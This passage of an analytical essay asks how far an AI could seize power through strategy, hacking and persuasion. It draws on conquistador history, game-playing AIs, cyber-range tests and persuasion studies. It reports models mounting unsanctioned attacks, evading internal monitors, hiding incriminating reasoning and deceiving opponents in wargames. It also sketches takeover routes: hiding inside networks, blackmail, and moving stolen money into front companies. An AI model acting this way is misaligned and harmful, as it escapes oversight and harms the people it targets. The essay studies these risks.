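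One commenter cited Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, which emphasises the germs that Europeans carried to the Americas. Kokotajlo replied that disease probably helped Cortés and Pizarro, mainly by causing chaos they could exploit, but that it had nothing to do with Afonso's success. He added that smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after Cortés had fled, and that it killed his allies too. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that reading history books had not changed his overall opinion.

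He may be overrating the conquerors' cunning, because much of the story comes from the conquerors. According to Matt Gardiner's *The Aztec Empire*, an article in an undergraduate history journal, Spanish accounts recast the conquest as a just war and portrayed the native population as childlike. A writer with that aim has a motive to present the locals as easy to fool.

The conquistador examples are also subject to a selection effect. Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked, arguing that these were the two biggest empires in the Americas and that the conquistadors did not have many failures. But some expeditions did fail. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with some 300 men, of whom only four are known to have survived. Estimating how often a small force wins would require a list of all the expeditions, including forgotten ones. One commenter asked why we do not see more takeovers today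 if small forces can do this, and suggested that powerful states might punish anyone who tried.

### Did intelligence make humans dominant?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares humans with other animals because people differ much less from one another than from other species. He argues that humans dominate the Earth because their brains have a slightly larger set of faculties, which lets them transmit culture more efficiently and accumulate knowledge and technology over generations. A modest advantage in general intelligence grew into an enormous advantage in power, and the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Humanity could end up in the gorillas' position if machines became more intelligent than people.

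In *Ethical Guidelines for a Superintelligence* (2015), a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objects that Bostrom has picked out one step from a long series of increases in brain size and complexity. The large increases before humans appeared brought no comparable gain in power. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence might stand to us as we stand to mice. Davis asks what would happen if it stood to us more as an elephant does to a mouse, since elephants have far bigger brains than mice but don't rule over them.

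One reply to Davis is that humans crossed a threshold that elephants did not, probably the ability to accumulate culture. I find this plausible as an account of the past, but it weakens the argument about the future, because humans have already crossed that threshold and nobody knows whether there is another one above us.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the inference from intelligence to power altogether. They treat power as the ability to change one's environment, and point out that modern people have much the same biology as ancient ones. Modern people can alter the climate because of accumulated knowledge and tools, and the institutions that use them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep growing, but they think people can stop very capable systems from acquiring great power, and that policy should concentrate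 on this.

The two sides agree more than they seem to, because Bostrom also attributes human power to accumulated culture. They differ over how much of that accumulation an AI could skip. Our species is about 300,000 years old and took up farming only in the last 12,000 or so, which suggests that brains alone don't achieve much quickly. An AI would not start from nothing, because pretraining gives it much of humanity's written knowledge. But it would not inherit factories, armies or legal authority, and the people who control them, unlike gorillas, can discuss the threat and prepare for it.

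### How far do the human cases apply to an AI?

The Swedish scores cover a narrow range of ability. The military gave the top mark to the best 4 per cent of conscripts, so the test cannot distinguish a clever 18-year-old from the cleverest man in the country, or either of them from a more capable machine. When competitors are this similar, luck and connections can easily decide who wins.

The trend line can't be meaningfully extended beyond the human range, because IQ scores only rank people against other people. For example, extending Zagorsky's upper estimate of $616 per IQ point would imply that a machine with an IQ of 1,000 would earn about $550,000 a year more than the average person, which is no threat to civilisation. Beyond the human range, the returns to intelligence could level off or rise steeply, and these studies give no reason to prefer either guess.

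An AI that ran many copies could also pursue many openings at once, so bad luck would affect it less than it would a manager, who has a single career. This helps more with applying for jobs than with staging a coup, because a failed coup warns everyone.

Speed helps most when thinking takes most of the time. In a coup, where officers have to choose a side before they know who is winning, a plotter who could follow every conversation and answer within seconds might have a real advantage. Cortés had to wait for his allies to decide and for their warriors to march, and faster thinking would have saved him little of that time.

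An AI's largest disadvantage is that it holds no office. The politicians had parties, the executives had boards or families, the coup plotters had commands, and Cortés could claim to speak for a king. An AI cannot stand for parliament or command a battalion in its own name. Singh's account suggests this handicap is worse than it sounds, because an officer willing to obey a machine would also have to believe that the other officers would obey it. The AI could avoid this problem by working through a person who already had authority, or by advising one, as in Sotala's example of the adviser whom no manager dares to overrule. It would then depend on that person's position and on keeping their trust.

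Experience may be harder to replace. Kokotajlo attributes the conquerors' cunning largely to practice. The Portuguese had spent more than a century capturing African ports and building forts, and Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done. An AI would have no practice at taking over the world. Kokotajlo suggests that superior intelligence might bring the same benefits, but his three cases cannot support this, because he describes the conquerors as more experienced than their opponents, not necessarily cleverer.

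## How well must the AI plan against opponents who respond?

Planning appears in some form on every list of takeover skills, and Kokotajlo's account of the conquistadors suggests that people learn it largely through practice. An AI would get most of its practice in training, so its planning ability would depend heavily on whether training can teach strategy.

In the board game Go, both players can see the whole board, the rules never change, and nobody disputes who won. A program can therefore play against itself millions of times, and its training procedure can reinforce whatever led to the wins. A government trying to win a trade dispute has a harder problem. It doesn't know how much economic pain its rival will accept, and the rival is hiding this. The rival may also do something that nobody had thought of as a move, such as arresting an executive. The outcome may take three years to appear,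 and by then an election or a recession could explain it just as well. If a threat works, other governments will prepare for it, so it may fail next time.

Strategy is hard to teach by reinforcement learning, which needs many attempts and a quick, reliable score. Developers who trained a model on real trade disputes might get a handful of attempts per decade. After each one, they would have to work out which of several hundred letters and concessions had led to the outcome, and by then the opponent would have changed. They could simulate the dispute and run it a million times, but the model would learn to beat the simulator, including by exploiting any mistakes its designers had made.

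Pretraining teaches a model a lot of strategy second-hand, through military histories, memoirs and business case studies. It's unclear how far this can replace dealing with people. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, the post that proposed watching for strategically superhuman agents, points out that in a very fast cycle of AI research, an AI would have to learn about humans almost entirely without interacting with them. The post suggests that this probably wouldn't keep an AI below superhuman strategy, but allows that it might.

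### Go: superhuman play with a blind spot

Even in Go, an easy case for an AI, a superhuman program can have weaknesses that an opponent can learn to exploit. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program only to beat it. This program practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query the copy to see how it would respond to any position. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

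The attacker was not good at Go, but it tricked KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones, and KataGo did not detect that the ring was in danger until it was too late to save it. The same trick worked on other superhuman Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to fix the problem:

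- KataGo's developer had added examples of the attack to its training. The new version never lost to the original attacker, but after some further training the attacker won 92 per cent of games. This took 8 per cent of the computing power that the defence had used.
- The researchers put KataGo through nine rounds of an arms race, in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. A new attacker then beat the final defender in 81 per cent of games, with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power.
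- They built a Go program on a different type of neural network. It lost to the same kind of attack.

Searching more positions per move helped the defenders, but the last attacker in the arms race still won 42 per cent of games when the defender searched more than 65,000, about a thousand times what it needs for superhuman play. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness, because a program trained only against itself has little incentive to explore positions that both sides misjudge.

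An AI that plans better than people on average could therefore lose to an opponent who found the right trick. Go should have favoured the defence, because the rules limit the attacker's moves and the researchers knew which attack they were trying to stop. The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects a military AI to have similar blind spots, especially when it is new.

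The result is less reassuring than it looks because the attackers needed a frozen copy of KataGo and a great deal of practice against it. The developer of a rogue AI would probably have such a copy, but it would become less useful if the AI kept learning after it escaped. Unlike KataGo, an AI that could reason in words might also notice partway through that it was being trapped.

### Diplomacy and other games with allies

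In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control European powers before the First World War, negotiate in private and can break any promise. In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning system. It inferred other players' beliefs and intentions from their messages, then wrote its own messages to advance its plans. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, Meta's paper in *Science*, reports that Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league, scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game. The games were in a fast format, against 82 people in all, according to *Human-level Full Press Diplomacy*.

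*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) found that Cicero, a Diplomacy-playing AI often cited as proof that AI can scheme, could win most games without having mastered communication and persuasion. Its advantage came mainly from choosing better moves for its pieces, the part of Diplomacy that most resembles Go. The result is also weak evidence of how Cicero would fare against people who played it every week and studied its habits.

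Another Meta program, Diplodocus, played a version of Diplomacy without messages, where players communicate only through their moves. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that expert players were struck by how it made moves they had learned to avoid. It once moved into Austria's home territory early in the game, which players would often see as an act of war. It also abandoned areas that humans would consider vital to seize others that were easier to defend. One assessment was that it "really pushed the skill ceiling" of the game. Experienced players had apparently mistaken some of their conventions for good strategy.

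Later work uses general-purpose language models with no special training for the game. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of one small model. Larger models tended to do better, but between 6 and 14 per cent of their orders were invalid. With more aggressive instructions, one small model won 9 games out of 10 instead of 3. There were no human opponents, so the results rank the models but don't show how any of them would do against a good human player.

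*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested AIs against people in a four-player game based on Risk, in which players see only part of the map, have secret objectives and can make non-binding deals. In 82 games, each with one human and three AIs, the humans won 41.5 per cent. When AI agents took over the humans' starting positions, a mixed group of models won 22.0 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from the human result. Gemini matched beginners, since the humans were university students and staff who played between one and six games each and received no tactical advice.

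The AI agents were also more generous than the humans. They promised troops to an opponent about six times as often per deal and were more likely to accept a first offer. Telling them to deceive opponents when necessary raised their win rate from 22.2 to 32.7 per cent. Some of their weakness therefore came from their disposition, perhaps because developers train these models to be helpful. A misaligned AI that wanted to win might not have this handicap, so tests of well-behaved models could underestimate it.

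Hidden information also causes more basic errors. In *Age of LLM* (2026), 15 models played 54 matches of a two-player war game in which neither side could see the whole map. About 58 per cent of the illegal moves came from models losing track of the state of the game. The most successful model, GPT-5.5, won more through consistency than deeper thinking, though it played only seven matches.

### Simulated crises

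Crisis wargames have even less structure. Players act as national leaders and choose from a wide range of actions, and much depends on guessing how far the other side will go.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another, for a total of 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced an intended action, and then chose its actual one. Both sides moved at once, and the announcement did not have to be true.

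The models' forecasts were often good. In games with no deadline, Claude Sonnet 4's predictions missed by an average of 85 points on an escalation scale that runs up to 1,000. It built trust by keeping its word when little was at stake, then escalated further than it had announced once the crisis turned nuclear. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline, while GPT-5.2 lost all four it played.

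This reversed in games with a time limit, where GPT-5.2 won six of eight and Claude won only two of six. In one game, Claude held a commanding lead with one turn left and took GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Gemini 3 Flash once wrote in its assessment that GPT-5.2's record of empty threats might hide preparations for a real attack, but it still predicted that GPT-5.2 would stop short of one, and lost.

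These failures matter for takeover because an AI planning in secret would rely on its opponents behaving as they had before. A government that has ignored a hundred minor incidents may react very differently once it believes its survival is at stake, and the AI would have little data on how. The models also never used any of the tournament's eight options for giving way, which ranged from a minor concession to complete surrender. An AI patiently plotting a takeover would presumably have to give way often, at least until it was ready to act.

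It's hard to know how much of this to believe. Some of the reversal may be due to the particular scenarios that had deadlines rather than to the deadlines themselves, and there were very few games. No humans took part, so we can't tell from Payne's tournament whether Claude's deceptions would work on a real government. A simulation's rules can also determine which strategy looks clever. In *Age of LLM*, for example, racing to build and launch a nuclear weapon was by far the most common way to win, largely because launches were secret and simultaneous.

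Payne also describes an earlier study in which Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and did not respond much to differences in their opponents' characters. Responding so little to an opponent's character is a weakness in a strategist, but the study dates from 2024, and the newer models Payne tested clearly distinguished between their rivals.

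### Forecasting real events

In forecasting tournaments, participants predict real-world events, which don't follow a written set of rules. Questions in the latest seasonal Metaculus Cup included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread to at least five people who had not been passengers on a particular ship. Participants can update their forecasts as news comes in, and they score more points the longer their forecasts stay close to the right answer.

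In September 2026 an AI won the cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One man in Texas built the winner, which beat hundreds of entrants. He estimates that he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, describes four quarterly contests in 2024 and 2025 between Metaculus's professional forecasters and a team of the best bots. The professionals scored higher in all four, and in three the gap was too large to put down to chance. They were still ahead of individual bots in May 2026.

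Two months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in the comparison worked largely alone, whereas they normally discuss and revise their predictions together. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the answer. But the institute admits that its comparison grows less reliable over time, and it plans to collect new human predictions.

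The cup isn't conclusive either, because its human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world and it covers only about four months. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, describes such wins as "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. The forecaster does think AI is now close to human performance, which he did not think a year earlier.

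Even full parity in forecasting would leave out much of what a strategist needs. A bot's prediction of the oil price doesn't change the price, but a plotter has to ask conditional questions whose answers depend on its own actions, such as whether an official would report a bribe if the plotter offered one. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement but still rate the AIs below top superforecasters on this skill.

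Forecasting is also weak on unprecedented events. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust slightly, and human and AI forecasters who did this have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. Nothing like an AI takeover has happened before, so an AI planning one would have no past frequencies to start from.

### Does foresight run out, or does it add up?

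Some people expect superhuman strategy to bring only small gains because nobody can foresee much. Suppose, for example, that two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match. If the second player decides by flipping a coin, the first will win half the time, however intelligent she is. Weisiger argues that war works somewhat like this, since armies learn to be unpredictable. Germany used a brilliant deception to defeat France in 1940, but the plan was a gamble, and the French and British could have cut off the attackers if they had reacted sooner. A superhuman planner might find the best available gamble, but it could still fail.

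He adds that opponents adapt. Drones have transformed the war in Ukraine, and both sides have responded with jamming equipment and nets. Any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target.

Some of the test results support him. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), leading language models beat humans at exploiting simple programmed opponents, but both fell to near chance against the most complex one. Forecasting may have a similar limit. According to *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026, and none, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten the market prices they were given. Perhaps the prices already reflected most of what anyone could have known.

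The opposing view is that a small advantage matters a lot if the AI can use it often enough. Suppose an AI wins 55 per cent of contests that would otherwise be even. Over 101 independent contests of equal importance, it would win a majority about 84 per cent of the time. Over 1,001 contests, that rises to about 99.9 per cent.

One of the developers behind Preseen, an AI forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, Hindustan Times reports, doubling his money about every two weeks on average. He is probably an outlier, since this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and another forecasting company made 6 per cent on a $100,000 portfolio over a few months. His return would also be hard to repeat with billions of dollars, because very large bets move the price. Still, his success is hard to explain if better forecasters can't beat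 the market.

There is little reason to think humans are already near the limit of planning ability. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters can judge events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judge events 60 days ahead. If people differ this much, a better planner than any of them might forecast even further ahead. Diplodocus, an AI that plays Diplomacy, found ways to improve on expert play in a game the experts presumably thought they understood.

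Each argument seems right about a different kind of contest. In activities like investing, hiring and winning contracts, small advantages accumulate because the AI makes many decisions, can survive losing some of them, and faces people who aren't specifically trying to defeat it. Small advantages accumulate much less in a few large confrontations with an alert opponent, where one defeat may end the attempt. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI would mainly face the first kind of contest while preparing in secret and the second kind once it acted openly. A modest strategic advantage might therefore be enough to gather a lot of money and influence, but surviving open conflict would take either a far larger advantage or so much preparation that opponents had little chance to respond.

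Weisiger's argument also needs some adjustment to apply to a single AI, because he is writing about countries that use AI against other countries. He expects nuclear weapons to keep protecting the states that have them. This protection depends on the attacker having something it can't bear to lose, and it isn't obvious what a government should threaten if its opponent is a program with copies in data centres around the world, including the government's own.

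### Can a takeover be rehearsed?

An AI that tried to seize power and failed would probably not get another chance. Its developers might delete it, and everyone else would be on guard against its successors. It would have to succeed on the first attempt, with plans it had never tested as a whole.

The AI could practise parts of the plan, however. Duffy and colleagues replayed single moments from a Diplomacy game between 30 and 120 times with different instructions, using about an eightieth of the computing that whole games would have needed. Developers of forecasting bots do something similar with real events, giving a bot only the information available before some past date, checking its predictions, then changing its instructions and running it again. A human who remembers what happened can't repeat the exercise in this way. An AI with enough computing power could rehearse a difficult negotiation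 thousands of times before starting it.

The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to measure what that decision caused, which nobody can do with a real trade dispute. If AIs became good at causal forecasts in Freeciv, that would be some evidence that simulation can teach the skill, although the real world is harder to predict.

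All these rehearsals depend on a good model of the opponent. When an AI rehearses against a copy of itself, the copy overlooks the same things, which may be why KataGo failed to see a trick that amateurs can learn. A simulated president would be only as realistic as the AI's understanding of the real one. The AI might predict the president correctly on ordinary days and wrongly in a crisis, as the models in Payne's tournament did with one another. Replaying history requires a model whose training data ends before the event, because a model that learned the outcome in training can't reliably ignore it.

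An AI could also test parts of its plan on real people, who would surprise it in ways a simulation would not. It might try out arguments on strangers or practise running a small company, and most of these trials would look like ordinary business. But it could not discreetly test responses to the riskier steps, such as how an army would react to losing control of its communications.

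## How far could hacking take it?

An AI that could break into its opponents' computers would have less need to guess what they would do. Governments, armies and companies write down most of their plans, and a president's private messages would probably reveal more about how he behaves in a crisis than memoirs would. Such information may be the most useful thing the AI could get from hacking, because it would make the rest of its plan easier to rehearse.

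Hacking could also supply money. In February 2025, hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from a single exchange, Bybit. That would cover an AI's early expenses many times over. But it is not much more than the billion-dollar budget that Grace's reading group discussed, which would leave an AI far short of outproducing the rest of the world. North Korea also has an army and nuclear weapons, and it is still far from dominating the world.

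Hijacked computers would give the AI somewhere to run where its developer could not switch it off. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, has found fast improvement in the skills an AI would need to copy itself, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. But a large model needs specialised chips, and most of these are in data centres whose owners tend to notice unauthorised use. An AI could also use hacking to shut down an opponent's systems at a moment of its choosing.

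Hacking would not make people obey an AI or give it factories. An AI that controlled every computer in a shipyard could copy the designs, wipe the files and stop the cranes, but it could not make the welders build a ship. It might direct them with false work orders until somebody checked with a manager. The owners could then disconnect the computers and restore them from backups.

### How good are current systems?

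AISI measures hacking skill partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small company and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish this range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

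The Institute also gives models shorter hacking tasks and estimates their time horizons at an 80 per cent success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the Institute's estimate of the horizon's doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026, which raised the implied yearly growth from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

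These estimates are better evidence of rapid progress than of its exact speed. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests cannot show where it would begin to fail. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task, to keep results comparable over time, so the results understate what the models can do.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety policy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

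- The model can find previously unknown flaws, of every level of severity, in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help.
- The model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI was judging its own product, but it had a reason not to exaggerate Astra's abilities, because the designation obliged it to strengthen its safeguards before release.

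Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, got a more mixed result. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges on real software and hardware, of which Astra solved 86 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Neither solved any challenge in the hardest group, and Astra did not successfully attack any "fully hardened targets". The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI's "hardened" refers to weaker defences than Irregular's "fully hardened", in which case Astra could defeat many good defences but not the best ones.

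Astra also scored 52 per cent on Irregular's evasion tasks, presumably tests of avoiding detection, against 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An AI secretly preparing a takeover might have to stay hidden for years, whereas a criminal who steals money and disappears can tolerate being noticed afterwards.

AISI also tested Astra in September, entirely in simulation, to see whether it would attack systems nobody had asked it to attack. It found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through a supplier the target trusts, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

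In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of one set of simulations, while Astra never did. AISI's and OpenAI's results may both be accurate, since the situations differed, but they suggest that good behaviour in one test is weak evidence of good behaviour in another. AISI's result also shows that Astra sometimes attacks targets without being told to.

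The strongest result came in December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a new range with much better security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Given only a goal, the models had to form hypotheses about the network, test them and build some of their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

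### What the simulations leave out

The ranges AISI used in the spring had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy was more realistic because its machines had automated protection, but it still had no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intruder. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other differences from a real company. The network was small, had no real users or cloud services, and ran with one of Windows's main protections turned off. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

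The absence of a security team probably matters most. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours, so a team that noticed the intrusion within two hours would have had plenty of time to cut it off. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

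AISI, on the other hand, calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Both claims are reasonable because they concern different things. A model would probably do better on the same range with more time, better tools or a human guide, so the results are a floor on its skill, but it could do worse against a network with people defending it.

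Many networks have nobody defending them, however. Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. A median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 such runs. An AI seeking money or computing power could try thousands of organisations and ignore those that kept it out, whereas a team of human hackers has to choose its targets. But an AI seeking to control a country would have to break into particular networks, such as those of its armed forces and leading AI developers, and these are likely to be among the best defended.

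Some evidence comes from real incidents rather than simulations. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that went wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents in one of its evaluations took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The software developer Simon Willison found this unsurprising, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off their safeguards. The AISI case therefore shows little about whether an AI could break out of a closed environment.

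An AI's advantage over defenders may also be brief. AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Defenders can use such models to find and fix flaws in their own systems that the AI could otherwise exploit. But Haigh advises organisations to identify and fix flaws within hours rather than days, which many currently cannot do.

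### From breaking in to holding power

Weisiger thinks hacking is the area where advanced AI is most likely to far outperform people, but he doubts that even an AI able to get past the best cyberdefences could leave an enemy defenceless. Cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia has had every reason to use everything it has. Many critical systems are also air-gapped (not connected to outside networks), and he sees no reliable way around this.

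Air gaps can fail, however. The Stuxnet program, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, reached an Iranian uranium enrichment plant that was not connected to the internet and destroyed perhaps a thousand centrifuges. Two of the world's most capable states had apparently worked on the attack for years, but it only delayed Iran, which replaced the machines and went on enriching uranium.

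Weisiger grants that an advanced AI might completely disarm its opponent with a cyberattack, but his more important argument is that the victor would still struggle to turn this into the political result it wanted. The United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq even though it did not lack military power. No message, however well phrased, can persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests, and people would probably resist harder if they suspected that an AI had written it.

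This problem seems at least as serious for a rogue AI as for the states Weisiger has in mind. The United States had well over 100,000 soldiers in Iraq at the peak of its deployment, and an AI that relied only on hacking would have none.

One reply is that an occupying power wants something from the people it defeats, such as a stable government, and an AI might not. If it wanted only to be left alone with its data centres, it would not care who governed afterwards, and disarming everyone would be most of what it had to do to make sure nobody could stop it.

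Data centres need electricity, spare parts and repairs, and people provide all of these. An AI that crippled the societies around it would cut off its own supplies. Hacking alone would not give it the robots or loyal workforce it would need to replace those people, and until it had them, a disarming attack would give it a major strategic advantage but not a decisive one.

A capable AI wouldn't attack openly until it was ready. Owners can disconnect an intruder only if they know about it, and if it has been in their systems for long enough, their backups may contain it too. An AI could spend years reading its opponents' plans, sabotaging rival AI projects (as in Sotala's Google scenario), and moving stolen money into legitimate companies that could buy their own servers and hire their own staff. By the time anyone investigated, much of the AI's power would no longer depend on access to other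 people's machines.

This is the strongest case for hacking as a route to power, and it depends on the AI staying hidden. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has broken into 50 organisations and each has a 1 per cent chance of discovering it in any month. If these chances are independent, the chance that none of them discovers it within a year is 0.99 to the power of 600, or about 0.2 per cent.

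Being caught once would not necessarily stop the AI, since companies regularly discover state hackers, who then carry on elsewhere. The discovery might not reveal the other 49 intrusions, or that an AI was responsible. But a government protects its hackers when someone traces an attack to them, whereas an AI's developer would try to shut it down.

The developer might also be the hardest organisation to hide from, because it can watch the AI's reasoning as well as its actions. This protection has weakened somewhat. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage.

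An AI with access to private files could also try blackmail, which is the closest hacking comes to making people obey. It might threaten to publish an official's messages, or to black out a city unless the government met its demands. A frightened official might comply for years. A government would be harder to control, because the demand would reveal the intrusion and the government could rebuild its systems while pretending to negotiate.

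## How far could persuasion take it?

An official who gives in to blackmail will keep looking for a way out, whereas one whom the AI has won over might go on helping willingly. Bostrom's term for this kind of skill, social manipulation, covers at least four different things:

- Shifting opinions: changing what large numbers of people think about a policy, a candidate or the AI itself.
- Deceiving a target: getting a particular person to believe something false and act on it, for example by approving a payment.
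- Recruiting helpers: finding people who will work for the AI, whether or not they know what they are working for.
- Building a coalition that obeys: getting an organised group to follow orders, including ones its members dislike, and to keep following them when others resist.

A takeover would almost certainly require deception, because an AI that prepares in secret has to mislead at least its developer. The AI would also need human helpers until it had robots to run its data centres. It would need an obedient coalition if it meant to govern people, but perhaps not if it only wanted to make sure that nobody could stop it. Winning over the public seems least important. Officers may join a coup they dislike because they expect other officers to join, and Hitler's speeches apparently won him few votes.

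Most persuasion experiments measure opinions. Researchers can easily ask people to rate a policy before and after a chat, but no ethics committee would let them test whether a chatbot can recruit people into a militia.

### Arguing against experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants, who held 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

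The AI models shifted opinions by about 13 points. Every group of humans did worse:

| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |

All of the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. As coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching narrowed the gap between them and the AI to about four points. None of the 275 humans in the first two experiments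 had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or a canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence. The canvassers may have been at a disadvantage because they had to type, and people may treat a £1 windfall more casually than their own savings.

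### Facts, training and accuracy

Speed accounts for much of the AI's advantage. It answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. This let the AI make about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters.

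An earlier study by some of the same researchers looked at what makes an AI persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. They compared several possible levers:

- Information: telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the participant's moral values worked worse than the simple instruction.
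- Training: the researchers trained a separate model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind. The persuader then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. This raised a small, freely available model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which put it level with a much larger commercial model.
- Size: ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points.
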